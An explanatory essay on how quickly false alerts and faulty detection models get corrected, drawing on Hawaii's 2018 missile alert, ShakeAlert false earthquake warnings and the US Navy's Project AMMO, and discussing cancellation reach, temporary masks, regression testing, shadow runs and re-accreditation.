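On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a second message withdrawing it. The USGS took about as long to announce its cancellation on X, but the delay in Hawaii was far more harmful. People who expect an earthquake within seconds can soon tell that the ground isn't shaking, but those who expect a missile may spend the whole 38 minutes believing that they are about to die.

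The causes also called for different corrections. An agency can reduce human errors like Hawaii's by requiring a second person to approve each alert, and it could introduce that rule the same day. ShakeAlert has no time for a second person to approve its alerts. Its operations team leader, Robert de Groot, said of the December alert that "nobody dropped the ball", according to The Washington Times (2025). The safeguards failed without any operator error, so the people who designed them have to make the correction.

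The Hawaiian correction reached people on the same phones that had received the false alert, which doesn't happen automatically. *Updating and Canceling Alerts* (2020), guidance from the US emergency management agency FEMA, explains that cancelling a Wireless Emergency Alert stops further broadcasts but doesn't notify the public. To correct a false alert, officials have to send a new one, and FEMA says they should use the same systems that carried the original. Even then, some people will miss the correction because they have left the area or switched alerts off.

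Agencies can measure this with a second figure beside the cancellation time:

reach of correction = recipients who get the correction within a set time ÷ recipients of the wrong alert

If a million people receive a false alert and 50,000 of them see a correction on social media within ten minutes, the reach is 5%. A second phone alert that reached 900,000 of them would have a reach of 90%. If the agency deleted the event after three minutes, the cancellation time would be three minutes in both cases.

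A technical fault can also mean that a correction reaches almost no one. When false reports of Californian earthquakes appeared in May 2015, the duty seismologist deleted them quickly, but a software problem kept the delete messages from reaching subscribers to the USGS notification service. The agency's own records would still have shown a fast cancellation. In 2011 an analyst accidentally deleted the report of a real earthquake near San Leandro, and subscribers received a message withdrawing it. The USGS restored the web page after about 39 minutes, but its software sent no second message because the magnitude had not changed.

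ShakeAlert has sent a correction to phones before. A test message with the wrong location caused a false warning in Ridgecrest, California, and a cancellation followed: "USGS ShakeAlert message cancelled. Investigating. If you protected yourself, well done." Insurance Journal (2023) dates the alert to May 2019, while Nolan (2023), in *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following False Alarm*, dates it to May 2020. The 2020 date must be right, because Insurance Journal also says that the alert came ten months after the Ridgecrest earthquakes of July 2019.

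This earlier case also complicates the claim that the December alert was ShakeAlert's first false alarm. De Groot made a narrower claim to KQED, calling it the first "through and through" false alert to result from something in the field. Anyone counting false alarms therefore needs to state whether the count includes test messages, since which part of the system went wrong makes no difference to people who take cover.

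*Developing post-alert messaging*, a study of ShakeAlert, provides a decision tree and message templates for such cases, partly because scientists and emergency managers worry that false alerts will damage trust in a system that is still unfamiliar. In *Seconds Matter*, a podcast episode about the December alert, Sutton and Bertola argue that reassurance should come from the same source and through the same channel as the warning. The rules don't guarantee this, because ShakeAlert (2025) only asks the companies that deliver its alerts to describe their plans for follow-up messages or explain why they have none.

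### Project AMMO

The best-known figures on correcting a military model faster come from Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), a US Navy programme. Its models help underwater drones recognise mines in sonar data and images. The Navy started the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, because existing models were inaccurate and slow to adapt.

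Part of the delay arose because engineers could update the recognition software on the Navy's drones only when a vehicle came back for hardware maintenance, according to *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by Domino Data Lab, the project's main software supplier. The project separated software updates from hardware maintenance. Axios reports in *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* that four other companies supplied tools for tasks such as tracking training runs and monitoring models in service.

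According to the Defense Innovation Unit, as reported by Verdict (2024), the time needed to update a model had fallen from six months to a few days. Later figures from Domino cover other stages.

| Who gave the figure | Before | After | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit, 2024 | 6 months | A few days | Updating a model |
| Domino, 2026 | 12 months | 6 days | Retraining |
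| Domino, 2026 | 6 months | 6 days | Putting the model on underwater drones |
| Domino's chief executive, 2026 | A year | A week | Getting ready for another country's mines |

If deployment starts only after retraining ends, Domino's two figures add up to 18 months before and 12 days after. If the two steps overlap, both totals are shorter. The last row is a hypothetical example from Domino's chief executive, Thomas Robinson, in which drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic then had to find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

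None of these figures is clearly measured from when a drone first misses a mine. Noticing the miss could take months, since a drone that overlooks a mine reports an empty seabed. The Navy would then have to find enough examples of the new mine, record them with sonar and label them. If those steps take 60 days and the rest takes 12, the correction time is 72 days. That would still be much shorter than 18 months, but reporting it as six days would be misleading.

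Domino received $16.5 million in 2025 and a follow-on contract worth up to $99.7 million in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* reports, citing Reuters, that the Navy intends to use the technology in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran has mined during the war. The software will monitor detection models in the field so operators can identify failures and send out corrections. This could shorten the time it takes to notice failures, provided the monitoring can recognise misses as well as false alarms.

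The public accounts of AMMO include no detection probability or false-alarm rate for any version of the models, so readers can't tell whether the updates made them more accurate. A naval officer told Verdict that the new models had trained against "an expanded threat environment", which is encouraging but isn't a test result. The programme began because the old models were inaccurate as well as slow, but the published figures cover only speed.

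The Navy's July 2026 AI strategy may strengthen the emphasis on speed. According to Domino, its main measure is "mean time to effect", the average time from raw sensor data to an operational result. A drone that wrongly classified a mine as harmless in two minutes would do well on this measure. The Navy would also need to report the share of correct results, and the slowest cases, because a mean can hide them.

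### Temporary fixes

An agency can often reduce an error long before it has a permanent correction. Three methods are common, and each has a drawback.

Raising the alert threshold is the quickest correction. Suppose most pipe lorries score between 0.6 and 0.85, and the agency raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.85. False alarms from the lorries fall from 20 a day to 2. But the higher threshold also applies to real launchers, so the software may now find 30 of every 50 instead of 45.

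The agency could instead mask the places where the errors occur, so that the software sends no alerts from them. If most of the lorries park at one pipe factory, masking the factory removes most of the false alarms and leaves the rest of the search unchanged. But an enemy who discovers the mask can park a launcher there, so every mask needs an owner and an expiry date. Analysts should also be able to see the mask on their maps, or they may take the lack of alerts as evidence that the site is empty.

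Disconnecting the Nevada stations from ShakeAlert was a similar measure. It stopped bad data from those stations, but with fewer stations, a real earthquake nearby may take longer to detect. A fault in one of the remaining stations also has more effect. One faulty station among ten near an earthquake supplies a tenth of the evidence, but a fifth if operators disconnect five of the others.

If the error first appeared with a new model, engineers can roll back to the previous version. This works only if they have kept the old model together with its threshold, calibration and preprocessing software. A rollback also brings back any errors that the new version had fixed.

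A temporary fix, or mask, can prevent most of the harm. If the pipe-lorry error occurs 20 times a day for two days and a mask then cuts it to twice a day, the total after 180 days is 396 errors instead of 3,600. But the agency should record the mask separately and keep counting the correction time until the underlying fault is fixed. Once the complaints stop, people may forget the fault, and the mask can stay in place for years.

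### Checking that an update does no harm

Retraining a model on new examples can make it worse at recognising old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the same internal numbers that the model used to recognise its earlier targets. If the new data contain only Iranian mines, training on them does nothing to preserve the model's ability to recognise Russian ones. Engineers reduce the problem by mixing old examples into the new training data.

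An overall score can hide forgetting. Here are invented results for two versions of a mine detector on 1,000 stored sonar images, each showing one mine.

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version found it** | 800 | 50 |
| **Old version missed it** | 90 | 60 |

Recall has risen from 85% to 89%, but the new version misses 50 mines that the old one found. If 45 of those are the same Russian type, and the collection contains 60 mines of that type, the new version will miss at least three in four of them, and a ship's crew in the Baltic would be much safer with the old version.

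To catch new errors introduced by a correction, testers run every new version on a collection of past cases, a practice called regression testing. For each type of target, they should count the cases that the previous version got right and the new version gets wrong. The collection should also include confirmed errors, with images that the engineers did not use for retraining.

According to the USGS implementation plan for Alaska, every change to ShakeAlert must pass thorough tests on a platform that replays about 200 earthquakes from the United States and elsewhere, along with large simulated earthquakes and examples of noise. The change must then run on real-time test servers for at least two weeks. A correction that follows these rules therefore takes at least two weeks, however quickly an engineer finds the fault.

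Both parts are necessary. ShakeAlert sent a little over 170 real alerts in about six years, or roughly one every two weeks. If alerts came at random, a two-week run would have about a one in three chance of containing none. Such a run can show that the new software is stable and copes with everyday noise, but not that it will handle a large earthquake or another coincidence of five bad stations. Replaying the recorded data from 4 December is a much better test of how it handles bad stations.

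Replaying real earthquakes can also show how many alerts a fix would delay. Five stations contributed to the false alert, so a rule requiring six would have blocked it. But ShakeAlert's stations are about 20 kilometres apart, according to FOX 5 DC's interview with McGuire, and a P-wave takes roughly three seconds to cover that distance. Waiting for more stations could use up several of the seconds people need to take cover. The USGS has said it wants to prevent false alerts while keeping detection extremely fast, so it cannot simply require more evidence every time.

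Running the new version in shadow mode tests it on live conditions that the stored cases may lack. The length of the trial should depend on how often the error occurs. To have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one situation that used to cause the error:

days of shadow running ≈ 3 ÷ average number of such situations per day

At 20 pipe lorries a day, a few hours would be enough to see one, and six days would provide about 120. For something that happens once a month, the trial would have to run for about three months. Even then, one correct result is little evidence that the fix is reliable, so rare errors need staged tests or replays.

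Trials can last a long time when a correction needs new sensors, as California's work on offshore earthquakes shows. According to Cal OES, about 70% of ShakeAlert's false and missed alerts in the state come from the area off Cape Mendocino where three tectonic plates meet. These errors are well known to result from having few instruments at sea. Researchers are testing whether fibre-optic cables on the seabed could act as sensors, and a test version of the warning system has received data from one cable in Monterey Bay, much further south, for almost a year. Faster retraining would do little to fix these errors, because no sensors are in place to collect the missing data.

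### Fast updates and renewed accreditation

Accreditation applies to one version of a model, and retraining produces a new one. If every version needs a full review, the review can take far longer than the retraining. NGA's scheme for computer-vision models, AGAIM, has offered companies a 90-day process. A six-day correction followed by a 90-day review takes 96 days, and the pipe-lorry error would occur 1,920 times in that period. Engineers who retrained every six days would have produced 15 newer versions by the time the review ended.

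Releasing updates without review is risky too. Suppose one update in ten introduces a new fault, which causes 100 errors a day for ten days before someone notices and rolls the model back. An unreviewed update would then cause 100 new errors on average, while waiting 90 days for a review would allow 1,800 old ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the agency should release the update at once.

Old and new errors often do different amounts of harm. A false alert about a lorry carrying pipes may waste a few seconds of an analyst's time, while the new fault may make the software miss launchers. In this example, the review is worth the wait if a new error does more than 18 times as much harm as an old one, assuming the review would catch the new fault. The ten-day estimate may also be too short, because misses produce few complaints and could continue for months.

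An agency that can contain an error quickly with a temporary fix has more time to test the permanent correction. If a mask has already cut the old error to twice a day, waiting 90 days for the review allows only 180 errors, and the review is worthwhile if a new error is more than 1.8 times as harmful as an old one.

Domino says AMMO achieved its speeds while meeting strict accreditation requirements, and mentions an "IL5" environment, a Pentagon security level for computer systems. That approval concerns where engineers handle the data and who has access, so an approved system can still produce a poor mine detector. Domino doesn't explain in the post who checks the accuracy of each new version, or how.

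A sensible compromise is for the accrediting agency to agree in advance on which changes engineers may make without a full review. It might allow retraining for the same sensor, target types and use, as long as the new version passes the regression tests, completes a shadow run and can be rolled back within an hour. It would require a full review for a new sensor, a new type of target or a new use, such as supporting strikes with a model that previously only suggested images to analysts.

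The agency would also need to watch for small losses that add up. If the rules allow each update to lose one percentage point of recall, ten updates could reduce recall from 90% to 80% without any of them failing a test. Testers can prevent this by comparing each version with both the version it replaces and the last one that had a full review.
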